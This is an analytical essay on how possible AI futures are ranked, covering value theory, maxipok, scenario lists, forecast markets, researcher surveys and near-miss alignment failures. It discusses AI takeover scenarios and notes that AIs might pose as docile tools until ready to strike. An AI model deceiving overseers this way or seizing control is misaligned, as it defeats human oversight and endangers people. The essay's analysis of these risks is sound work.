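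Forethought's later essay appeals to another intuition, that no future seems good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. I find this easy to accept on behalf of almost anyone, but it implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the best future.

 To show that it is a mostly-great future, the same intuition would have to hold against a 50% chance of the best one.

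### How a good world could lose most of its value

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their case by observing that religious believers, environmentalists, socialists and opponents of abortion disagree about almost everything, but each group sees some feature of today's world as a moral catastrophe. Their own example is farming, in which tens of billions of animals a year live in misery. They suggest that this alone may cancel most or all of the gains in human welfare. Past societies often failed to notice their worst wrongs, so a rich and happy society might also overlook its own.

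Common-sense utopia may be too small. A flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system. But if expanding does nothing for the people who already exist, they may not bother to do it, and nobody would notice the loss.

A future's value also depends on the kind of population it contains. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the best use of fixed resources might be to support an enormous number of modestly happy lives. On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and makes it worse if its wellbeing falls below that. A future of happy but very short digital lives could have negative value on this view, even though the total view might rate it highly.

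Society could also make opposite mistakes with digital minds. It might own them as software and give them much worse lives than they could have had, or it might give them full voting rights, after which they multiply and outvote humans on everything. For someone who thinks human values have special importance, the second policy could lose nearly all of the future's potential value.

How good a future is also depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only conscious experience, while objective-list theorists also value goods such as knowledge and friendship for their own sake. Today both groups favour much the same policies, because money, health and education serve either aim. A civilisation that can design minds would have to choose between the two aims. If it fills space with blissful machines that never learn or befriend anyone, a hedonist may consider the outcome excellent,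 while an objective-list theorist may see almost total waste.

The first settlers of space might permanently seize resources there. Dividing the resources equally among everyone alive at the time would prevent this, but could leave whole galaxies with people who have no use for them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. In a simple version, each factor gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best feasible level:

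V = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ

Suppose a future scores 0.8 on each of the five factors above: its size, its population, its treatment of digital minds, its idea of wellbeing and its use of space. The average is 0.8, but the product is 0.8⁵ = 0.328, so the future achieves about a third of its potential and is not mostly great. To reach 90% of its potential, it would have to score almost 0.98 on each factor. If four factors are perfect and the fifth scores 0.1, the average is 0.82 but the future loses nine-tenths of its value.

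The model is most convincing for factors that do multiply. On the total view, halving both the number of people and their average wellbeing leaves a quarter of the value. It is less clear that beauty and fairness work this way, since a just but ugly world does not seem worthless. If some goods add instead, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, and a mostly-great future becomes easier to reach. The result also depends on how finely the factors are divided, because ten factors that each score 0.8 leave about 11% of the possible value.

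### Fussy and easygoing views

A moral view is fussy if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by its standards, and easygoing if many different futures do. MacAskill and Moorhouse examined views on which value can grow without limit and views on which it has an upper bound, and concluded that most of the plausible ones are fussy.

The total view sets no upper limit on value. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a civilisation that uses 1% of the reachable galaxies well and wastes the rest achieves about 1% of the value it could, even if its citizens are as happy as anybody could be.

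If value has an upper bound and a common-sense utopia already achieves 95% of it, all the remaining galaxies can add only 5%. But even tiny flaws could still matter a great deal, depending on how bad things are counted. Suppose the value of happiness is capped but the badness of suffering is not. As a vast civilisation with one miserable person in every million grew, its extra happiness would add almost nothing, while its extra suffering would keep making the outcome worse.

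Easygoing views are possible, but they need more careful construction than "people should be free and happy". It is unclear whether this counts against them. Someone who is more confident that a common-sense utopia is excellent than that any formula for value is right could reasonably reject the formulas that give it a low score.

MacAskill drew a practical conclusion from these arguments. Let S be the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and let F be the average value of the future if we do, as a fraction of the best feasible one. The expected value is S × F. For illustration he used S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own views:

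- Raising S to 1 adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2% of the best feasible value.
- Raising F to 1 adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%.

On these numbers, the shortfall in quality is 36 times as large as the risk of not surviving. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing that risk. With S = 0.99 and F = 0.01, the ratio is 9,801. These ratios compare the sizes of the two problems, not how much anyone can do about them. MacAskill considered this the strongest argument against his approach, and he claimed only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

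### Are likely futures all or nothing?

The usual defence of maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, is that survival almost guarantees a near-best future, so F is close to 1 and there is little left to improve. Forethought's more detailed reconstruction of this defence can be set out in four steps.

1. Likely futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and no action available to us can move an outcome outside them. The essay calls this claim Dichotomy.
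2. Some actions can change the probability of ending up in the low cluster.
3. Differences in value within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters.
4. Therefore an action can do a great deal of good only by making the low cluster less likely, which is to say by reducing existential risk.

A formula makes the last step clearer. Set the value of an existential catastrophe at zero. Let P be the probability of avoiding one and K the expected value of the future if we do. Compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which one simply wastes the time or money:

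EV(*x*) − EV(*b*) = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, the good it does by changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, the good it does by changing how well things go if there is no catastrophe. If Dichotomy is true, no action changes K much, so the trajectory impact is always small.

Forethought accepts steps 2 and 3 for the sake of argument and disputes Dichotomy. The best support for Dichotomy comes from Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time, much as objects that come close enough to a planet fall in while those far enough away escape. On this view, a civilisation that could reach 1% of its potential would go on to reach perhaps 90%.

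The essay's counterexample is an immortal dictator who rules the world. He might discover what is good and not care, or he might refuse to learn it because he suspects that moral knowledge would change his aims. How good the future is would then depend on his tastes, and it could fall almost anywhere on the scale. This shows that intermediate futures are possible, but a defender of Dichotomy can answer that such a dictator is unlikely and that free people with good advice would do better.

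There is a more interesting defence based on wealth. Suppose a person's preferences have the form

U = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral aims. Each extra unit of *x* adds less than the one before, while *g* keeps rising at a steady rate. A person who owns a galaxy has no use for another billion houses, so even a weak wish to do good should eventually absorb most of their spending.

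Forethought points out that some selfish wishes do not fade in this way. A person might want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or compete with many others to be the richest person alive. Moral aims can also be mistaken. For example, a very rich believer might spend everything on building more and more temples. The argument from wealth therefore gives some reason to expect that people will use most of the cosmos for their moral aims, but no reason to expect that those aims will be good.

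Another defence appeals to an upper bound on value. A simple bounded theory adds up everyone's wellbeing, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, and then applies a function *f* that always rises but never passes a ceiling:

V = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)

If a theory sets a low ceiling on how good the future can be, any large and happy civilisation comes close to it, and the main danger is extinction. But if it takes thousands of flourishing galaxies to get near the ceiling, value keeps growing with size through most of the range, and many futures fall between extinction and the ceiling. Bounded theories are also attractive because they avoid "fanaticism", the demand that people accept a sure loss for a tiny chance of an enormous enough gain.

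Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly every other use. A civilisation would then either find that use and devote itself to it, or achieve almost nothing. Forethought rejects this argument too, partly on the general ground that different groups may divide the resources between them. If a group that knows the best use gets 30% of the galaxies and the others waste theirs, the future achieves about 30% of its potential.

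A defender could reply that the groups would trade. *Stratified Utopia* describes a future in which ordinary values, such as parties, children and the respect of friends, get the resources near Earth, while more exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, get distant galaxies. People who want a pleasant life at home would give up very little, and those with exotic aims would gain nearly everything. This trade could produce a near-best future even if only a minority wants one. It works less well when several groups have conflicting exotic aims, because they all want the distant galaxies.

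Forethought's other general objection is that Dichotomy depends on being sure about both morality and the facts. Suppose someone is evenly split between a theory on which common-sense utopia is nearly perfect and one on which it is nearly worthless. If both theories' values can be put on a common scale, the expected value of common-sense utopia is about half of the maximum, a middle value that Dichotomy rules out. The objection is weaker without a common scale, and finding one for rival moral theories is hard.

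Even if intermediate futures are likely, present efforts to improve them might have no lasting effect. Forethought again answers that lock-in could make the effects last, especially if humans hand control to AI. It suggests that major treaties on digital rights and space should expire unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban claims on resources in space. I doubt everyone will accept that such measures could have lasting effects, but with so much at stake, the possibility matters even if it is uncertain.

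The strongest reply is probably that the benefits of locking in an institution are harder to predict than those of preventing extinction, because the people who lock it in may be wrong about what is good.

Bostrom's position was more cautious than Dichotomy. He thought the concept of existential risk is most useful when plausible futures divide fairly cleanly into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when many fall in between.

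### Two policies, two rankings

Forethought gives an example in which following maxipok leads to a harmful policy. Small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they will. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce diversity and lock in more authoritarian rule, permanently lowering the value of civilisation by 5%. If civilisation is worth 100 without the government, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it 95. Someone following maxipok would still accept it. If the risk were 6%, accepting would be the better choice on either scale.

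A graded scale can also change the ranking of two policies that both help. Suppose that humanity currently has a 90% chance of survival and that the future is worth 60 out of 100 if it survives, for an expected value of 54. A government can afford one of two policies:

| Policy | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better defences against engineered viruses | 95% | 60 | 57 |
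| Fair rules for sharing power over AI | 90% | 80 | 72 |

On a two-class scale that counts any future above 50 as a success, the defences rank higher because they raise the chance of success from 90% to 95%, and the rules on AI get no credit. On the graded scale, the rules score 15 points higher than the defences. In the formula, the rules have a trajectory impact of 18 and the defences have an existential impact of 3.

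The cut-off can also change the result. If only futures worth at least 70 counted as successes, and every surviving future had exactly the value in the table, the defences would have no chance of success and the rules would have a 90% chance. People who use two classes therefore have to justify where they put the cut-off. A graded scale avoids that problem, but its users have to justify every number on it. The 80 in this example is much harder to estimate than the 95%.

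### How the theory of value changes the ranking

The grades also depend on which theory of what makes a future good is used. Suppose a government must choose between a cautious policy, which makes it likely that people stay in the solar system, and a bold one, which takes more risk for a chance to settle other star systems. The table gives invented probabilities for three outcomes and the value of each outcome under three such theories.

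| Outcome | Cautious policy | Bold policy | Total view | Bounded view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 10% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Happy solar system | 80% | 20% | about 0 | 90 | −1 |
| Thriving galaxies with some misery | 10% | 50% | 100 | 100 | −50 |
| **Expected value, cautious policy** | | | 10 | 82 | −5.8 |
| **Expected value, bold policy** | | | 50 | 68 | −25.2 |

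The bold policy is much better on the total view, because one solar system has very little value compared with the galaxies. On the bounded view caution is better, because the happy solar system already achieves most of the value possible, and reaching the stars would add too little to justify an extra 20% risk of extinction.

A suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, also favors caution, but because even a small proportion of misery adds up to a vast amount across many galaxies. The version in the table assigns no value to happiness, so it ranks the empty universe highest.

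Less extreme versions count happiness but give suffering extra weight. Suppose the galaxies contain 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. With equal weights, they score 95. If suffering counts ten times as much, they score 50, and if it counts twenty times as much, they score zero. MacAskill tentatively estimates, allowing for uncertainty between moral views, that bad things deserve about four to ten times the weight of good ones. He suspects that work on achieving very good futures is generally a higher priority than work on preventing astronomical suffering, but he is far from certain.

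Suffering-focused writers also doubt that human control is an improvement. Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, cites Brian Tomasik's estimate of only a 52% chance that human-controlled advanced AI would lead to less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AI. On Soares's scale, by contrast, going from misaligned AI to AI that pursues humanity's ideals raises the outcome from near zero to utopia. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how cruel or competitive a human future would be, and Soares's ideal version of alignment is much more demanding than human control. But people who agreed on these points could still grade the same future differently if they disagreed about how much happiness it takes to outweigh a life of misery.

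## Scenario lists, and the probabilities people give them

One way to compare futures is to name a few and ask how likely each one is. This is simpler than grading them, which requires a theory of value and many guesses about distant galaxies.

### Five worlds

The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak borrowed the format of *Five Worlds of AI* (2023) from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo named five worlds we might live in, depending on how the field's central open questions turn out. His worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so we already live in one of them but don't know which. The future of AI also depends on laws and human choices, so Aaronson and Barak allowed that we might end up in a mixture of their worlds or move between them. They concentrated on extreme cases and gave no probabilities.

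The list works as a decision tree. Does AI fizzle? If not, does civilisation recognisably continue? And is the result good?

| World | AI fizzles? | Civilisation recognisably continues? | Good result? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | – | – | AI raises productivity but disappoints, much as nuclear power did |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Yes | AI remains a tool, changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and reduces poverty |
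| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | No | Similar technology brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite |
| Singularia | No | No | Yes | AIs that improve themselves treat people as benevolent gods would |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | No | Equally powerful AIs cause human extinction, out of hostility or indifference |

The second question is whether AI is a tool or something like a new species. In Futurama, most people feel no more inferior to their AI than to a car that outruns them, while in Singularia the AIs are to us as we are to *Homo erectus*. One reader of the post suggested that this distinction explains why people worried about AI agree on so little, since one camp argues about Futurama and AI-Dystopia and the other about Singularia and Paperclipalypse.

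It may be hard to tell which world we are living in. Aaronson and Barak noted that the AIs of Paperclipalypse might pretend to be docile tools until they were ready to strike, in which case the world would look like Futurama until then.

The third question is the least clear. Aaronson and Barak wrote that some people could call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether modern technology has mainly lifted billions out of poverty or mainly entrenched inequality. For example, if AI doctors cure most diseases but five companies own nearly everything, those facts alone don't determine which label fits.

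A reader, Isaac Grosof, objected that only the treatment of humans distinguishes the last two worlds, and he didn't find that difference very important. He defines Singularia as any future in which some kind of being lives an interesting and joyful life, and Paperclipalypse as one in which nothing joyful ever happens again. The earlier case of an AI that kills everyone and fills the galaxy with happy digital minds is a Paperclipalypse by Aaronson and Barak's definitions but a Singularia by Grosof's. His definitions are closer to Soares and Bensinger's seven bins, which sort futures by their overall value.

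The physicist John Preskill asked where a world in which we all become cyborgs would fit. Aaronson replied that "Cyborgia" was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither.

Yudkowsky objected to the description of Paperclipalypse, in which the AIs typically have one strong and oddly specific goal. He wrote that an AI could instead have thousands of desires, most of them easy to satisfy, while the rest would be enough to use up all the nearby galaxies. If none of them required happy humans, the result for us would be the same. Barak answered that a thousand such goals were basically the same as one. He doubted that AIs would have goals of this kind, since most people recoil from any aim that would use up even the Earth. He also thought an AI that cannot predict the distant future would have reason to conserve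 other species in case they proved useful.

Barak's last argument gives an AI a reason to keep some humans, but not to keep them free or happy. A few thousand people in a reserve, or perhaps a store of frozen DNA, might be enough insurance. The reserve would be neither Singularia nor extinction.

Aaronson and Barak used the list to think about regulation. In Futurama, governments would need antitrust and open-science rules to keep power from concentrating, and might require trials for AI systems as they do for drugs. In Singularia, regulation would be unnecessary. In Paperclipalypse, ordinary rules could delay human extinction by a few years at most, and only something like a worldwide ban with military enforcement might prevent it. They suggested that people might therefore want to concentrate on the other scenarios, regardless of how likely Paperclipalypse is.

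That advice makes sense only if people can't affect which of the last two worlds they get. But Aaronson and Barak said the AIs of Singularia might be benevolent "by careful design". If design matters, rules that give designers a few more years could make Singularia more likely, and the delay would be worth a great deal.

### Tegmark's twelve aftermaths

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve "aftermath scenarios". They are easiest to compare by who is in control and whether humans still exist.

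| Humans exist? | Who is in control? | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Superintelligent AI | **Benevolent dictator**: an AI runs society by strict rules that most people accept. **Zookeeper**: an AI keeps some humans, who feel like animals in a zoo. |
| Yes | Nobody alone | **Libertarian utopia**: humans, cyborgs and superintelligent machines live side by side under property rights. |
| Yes | Humans, in part | **Gatekeeper**: an AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little. **Protector god**: an AI helps people in secret, so that they still feel in control. |
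| Yes | Humans, who own a superintelligence | **Enslaved god**: people confine an AI and use the technology it invents. |
| Yes | Humans, without a superintelligence | **Egalitarian utopia**: people share wealth and abolish property. **1984**: a surveillance state forbids the research. **Reversion**: people return to a simpler, pre-industrial life. |
| No | Superintelligent AI | **Conquerors**: AIs get rid of humanity. **Descendants**: AIs replace humanity gently, and people come to see them as worthy children. |
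| No | Nobody | **Self-destruction**: humanity wipes itself out before it builds a superintelligence. |

Whether humans or AI are in control doesn't determine how good a future is. In the enslaved god scenario, the AI could end poverty or make one family the permanent rulers of the Earth, depending on who gives the orders. If the AI is conscious, its condition matters as well.

The "conquerors" and "descendants" scenarios could end with the same universe, one with machines and no people. They differ in how humanity ends and in what the last humans think of their successors. Most people would probably prefer one scenario to the other, but someone who judges only the final state of the world has no reason to.

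The libertarian utopia may also be temporary. Machines much cleverer than humans could trick them into signing away their property, and anyone with nothing left to sell might starve. One scenario in the table can therefore turn into another.

The five worlds have no obvious place for a future in which humanity destroys itself, for example in a nuclear war, before anyone builds a superintelligence. In AI-Fizzle, AI progress stalls, whereas here a war cuts it off. A trader on the prediction market Manifold asked whether such a future would count as AI-Fizzle, and another called it "a very technical form" of AI-Fizzle. Anyone who gives AI-Fizzle a probability has to decide whether to include these cases.

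### Four ways to survive

Hawthorne's "survival stories", which he wrote with the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Simon Goldstein, sort futures by what prevents a catastrophe. The three began with the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then asked what could stop it. They arrived at four answers:

- **Technical**: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural**: people ban the dangerous research.
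- **Alignment**: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- **Perfect safety**: some powerful AIs have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If *f*₁ is the chance that the first fails, *f*₂ the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on, then

P(destruction) = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄

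If each step has a 50% chance of failure, the overall risk is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. Someone who puts the risk below 1% and considers the four equally promising must believe that each has at least a 68% chance of success if the earlier ones fail. The formula doesn't supply any of these numbers, but an optimist who uses it has to state the assumptions behind a low estimate.

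In a published reply, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh praised the approach but found the model incomplete. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, partial extinction and serious threats to people's autonomy as existential threats. Vredenburgh would add very low wellbeing, because AIs might compete with people for resources until average human wellbeing was so low that the situation was as bad as extinction.

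Vredenburgh's other objection concerns how a catastrophe happens. She drew on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an abrupt attack, and accumulative risks, in which many connected systems slowly become fragile until a shock makes them collapse. Her example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis. No bank plans one, but years of low reserves leave the whole system vulnerable to a shock.

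Accumulative risk is a problem for the formula, which assumes that the first success ends the danger. Even if scientific barriers stop AI at a modest level, armies, power grids and banks could all come to rely on it and then collapse together. If the technical story has a 50% chance of coming true, and such a collapse then has a 5% chance of happening, the collapse adds 2.5 percentage points to the 6.25% above.

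It also makes a ban harder to bring about. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne thought an accident was more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban, much as nuclear accidents turned people against nuclear power. But a system that is slowly becoming fragile may give no such warning, because it absorbs small shocks until it reaches a tipping point. Vredenburgh suggested monitoring the system's resilience, as central banks do when they test how commercial banks would cope with a crisis. She also saw a moral problem in waiting for accidents, because a regulator who deliberately left safety rules weak in the hope of a useful disaster would be using its victims merely as a means.

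Like hazard lists, the survival stories give little information about the world that results. A technical barrier, for example, could lead to either Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and both would count as survival.

### Forecasts of the five worlds

People have assigned probabilities to Aaronson and Barak's worlds. *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site that scores its users for accuracy. The question will close at the end of 2049. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* is a play-money market, and Manifold's moderators are supposed to decide the answer in 2150.

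| World | Metaculus, July 2025 (230 forecasters) | Metaculus, October 2025 (245 forecasters) | Manifold, December 2025 (77 traders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 25.5% together with Paperclipalypse | 10% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 29.9% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 26.3% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 18.3% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | See AI-Fizzle | 7% |

The October forecast moved slightly towards worlds in which AI remains a tool. The gap between the two sites is much larger than that shift. Futurama and Singularia together get 74% on Manifold and 47% in the July forecast on Metaculus.

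The decision tree helps show where the two groups disagree. The July forecasters gave 52% to the two worlds in which civilisation recognisably continues and 37% to the two in which it doesn't. Manifold's traders gave 45% to each pair. The difference isn't huge, and some of it might be because Manifold's deadline is a century later, which gives AI longer to transform everything.

The groups differ far more about whether things go well. If civilisation recognisably continues, Metaculus users give AI-Dystopia a 48% chance and Manifold users give it 20%. If it doesn't, the chance of Paperclipalypse is 45% on Metaculus and 16% on Manifold.

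### Why markets understate extinction

Part of the gap comes from how the market rewards traders. A share in Paperclipalypse pays out if AI causes our extinction, but no trader would then be alive to collect. To someone who only wants to make a profit, the share is worthless even if extinction is nearly certain. Betting against Paperclipalypse is also safe for that person, because the bet loses only if the trader is dead.

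Suppose every trader believes there is a 40% chance of Paperclipalypse, a 30% chance of Futurama and a 30% chance of Singularia. If all of them trade only for profits they can spend, Paperclipalypse falls to zero and the other two rise to 50% each. In general, if *q* is the chance of extinction and *pᵢ* the chance of some world with survivors, that world's price becomes

*pᵢ* / (1 − *q*)

The market's prices would then contain no information about the probability of extinction. People who put it at 1% and people who put it at 90% could agree on every price, provided they agreed on the relative probabilities of the other worlds.

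The actual price is 7%, so traders must have other motives. Manifold's definition is "extinction or similar", so somebody might survive to be paid. Some people may bet to express an opinion. One trader suggested that people might buy because they expect the perceived probability to rise, which would let them sell at a profit long before 2150. The market's creator admitted that both 2050 and 2150 are too late for profit-seeking bets. The bias pushes the price of Paperclipalypse down, but nobody can calculate a correction without knowing why people traded.

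Metaculus has a weaker form of the same problem. Its forecasters earn scores instead of buying shares, and nobody will award scores after extinction. A forecaster who cared only about the final score would therefore ignore that possibility, though one who wanted to give an honest opinion would still take it into account.

The missing payout cannot explain the whole difference, because Manifold's traders also rate AI-Dystopia much lower, and in that scenario plenty of people would survive to collect their winnings. Excluding Paperclipalypse, AI-Dystopia has about 30% of the remaining probability in the July forecast on Metaculus but only about 10% on Manifold. Manifold's traders seem to be more optimistic in general, or at least more willing to bet on good outcomes.

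Traders can avoid the payout problem by betting on something that people will observe before any catastrophe. In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), they bet on whether AI researchers' median estimate in a later survey will be above 5%. In 2026 traders put the chance of that at 69%. A pessimist can win this bet and collect the winnings, but the odds predict only what researchers will think, and the researchers may be wrong.

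### What AI researchers expect

The survey in question comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It asks people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines this as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. Respondents then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity:

1. Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing
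2. On balance good
3. More or less neutral
4. On balance bad
5. Extremely bad, such as human extinction

In an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% each time, but individual answers varied widely. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it no chance.

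Many individuals were also unsure. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68.3% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Dividing probability among outcomes in this way is different from picking the outcome one expects. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, in which 48.5% expected a good long-term impact, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is the share of respondents, about ten people, who expected an extremely negative impact, not the probability that researchers gave it. Someone who gives such an impact a 30%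 chance might still expect a good one.

AI Impacts also asks directly about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which in 2023 produced higher numbers than the five steps did. According to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, while between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance.

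This is odd, because if extinction and disempowerment are both extremely bad, they should be no more likely than extremely bad outcomes as a whole. The five-step question also assumes that very capable AI arrives, which should raise its figure. The wording may have influenced people, or different people may have answered each version. But some respondents may also think that humans could permanently lose control without the outcome being extremely bad. The obvious example is a pleasant life under a benevolent AI, which respondents would have to place on the five-step scale for themselves.

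The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers gave their answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, which drew 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

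These figures come from a small part of the field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in such venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It's hard to say which way these biases push the estimate of extinction, because someone who expects rapid progress might welcome or fear it.

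The wording of a question also affects the answers a great deal. Portfolio reports that respondents in the same round put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and on the automation of every occupation by 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a gap of 56 years suggests that many respondents don't have settled views. Their estimates of extinction deserve at least as much caution. The rise from 5% to 10% is still worth taking seriously as a sign of growing concern, but it doesn't measure the risk.

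### Where would a near miss go?

In one scenario, an AI has learned that people want to stay alive, but not that some would rather die than suffer. It takes control of the world and cures every disease it can. It keeps the people it can't cure conscious and in pain for thousands of years, and doesn't let them refuse treatment.

None of the five worlds fits this outcome. In AI-Dystopia, AI is still a tool that people use, which this AI is not. It isn't a benevolent god either, and humanity hasn't gone extinct. A forecaster on Metaculus would have to stretch the meaning of Paperclipalypse to cover this outcome or leave it out.

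The other lists are little better at classifying a world in which an AI tortures people by trying to keep them alive. Tegmark's zookeeper is the closest of his twelve scenarios, because the AI is in control and the humans are unhappy, but it describes this world poorly. In the model of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the loss of autonomy puts this world alongside a painless extinction. On AI Impacts' scale it would be "extremely bad", the same rating as extinction, although many of its victims would prefer extinction.

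One commenter on Manifold found Paperclipalypse less and less convincing because alignment that is imperfect but not a total failure "might be very doable". That may well be right. But if Tomasik is also right that better alignment research can make near misses more likely, the forecast for Paperclipalypse could fall, which would look like progress, while expected suffering rose.

*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, unlike the other lists, has room for some near misses in its twelve categories. The seventh from the top covers worlds in which an AI takes over with good results for people, perhaps because its goals are close enough to ours. The eleventh covers worlds in which it keeps people alive who would prefer to die. The lowest, "Hyper risk", is for an AI whose makers carry out an otherwise successful training plan with a minus sign in the wrong place, so that it deliberately maximises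 human suffering. The post treats that mistake as extremely unlikely. But an AI that comes close to sharing human values could lead to any of these three outcomes, depending on which part it gets wrong.

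## Near misses: AI that is almost aligned

The extreme case of a near miss is an AI that maximises human suffering because of a misplaced minus sign. Its makers got almost everything right, but the outcome is worse than if they had completely failed to align it.

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses "near miss" in its dictionary sense of something that falls just short of success. An attempt to align an AI comes close to its target, and the AI does great damage partly because the attempt came so close. In a wide miss, the AI's goals have nothing to do with human values, as with the paperclip maximizer. "Near miss" means nearly the opposite in accident safety, where it refers to an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, such as two airliners passing within fifty metres of each other and landing safely.

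Tomasik also gave a general test that applies to people. A near-miss catastrophe happens when one agent tries to give another a goal, the goal changes slightly on the way, and the outcome is worse than if the first agent hadn't tried. In 2016, hackers sent John Podesta, chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, a fake Google security warning. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, and one of them, Charles Delavan, replied that the warning was legitimate and advised a new password. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His almost correct reply helped the hackers get into the account, whereas gibberish would have done no harm.

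### How an AI comes to have bad goals

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) sorted AI outcomes that could contain a great deal of suffering into three types, based on how the AI came to have its goals.

| Type | What the builders did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled AI gone bad | They gave the AI exactly the goals they wanted, but they wanted the wrong things | Religious fundamentalists build an AI that punishes sinners |
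| Near miss | They knew the risks and tried to get the goals right, but made a mistake | An AI fills space with human-like creatures, and a programming error makes their living conditions miserable |
| Uncontrolled AI | They never intended the AI to have these goals, or never intended it to take over | An AI simulates the evolution of life in enough detail to create animals that suffer, because it wants to know how common aliens are |

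The types describe how an outcome comes about, so the same outcome could belong to any of them. For example, a galaxy full of simulated people in pain could result from the builders' wish for revenge, a mistake in the settings, or research that nobody asked the AI to do.

Gloor's near misses also include some AIs whose values are fine, such as one that cares about sentient minds in the proper way but acts in harmful and unpredictable ways because it starts from bad assumptions about the world or reasons badly about decisions. An AI modelled on the human brain might end up with nearly human values without anyone planning them. Gloor would call it uncontrolled, while someone who only measures the distance between its goals and ours would call it a near miss.

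### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik illustrated near misses with two scenarios. In SignFlip, an AI perfectly represents humanity's value function V, assuming humanity has one, and its makers tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then hits the computer's memory and puts a minus sign in front of V. Maximising −V means minimising V, so the AI brings about the worst future it can.

Suppose V gives a flourishing galaxy 100 points, an empty one 0 and one full of torment −1,000. An AI that maximises V chooses the flourishing galaxy. If the sign is flipped, the scores become −100, 0 and 1,000, and the AI chooses the galaxy full of torment.

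The flip does this much damage only because the AI had learned V so accurately. If it had learned to maximise the number of smiling faces instead, a flipped sign would make it minimise that number, and an empty galaxy would fully achieve that goal.

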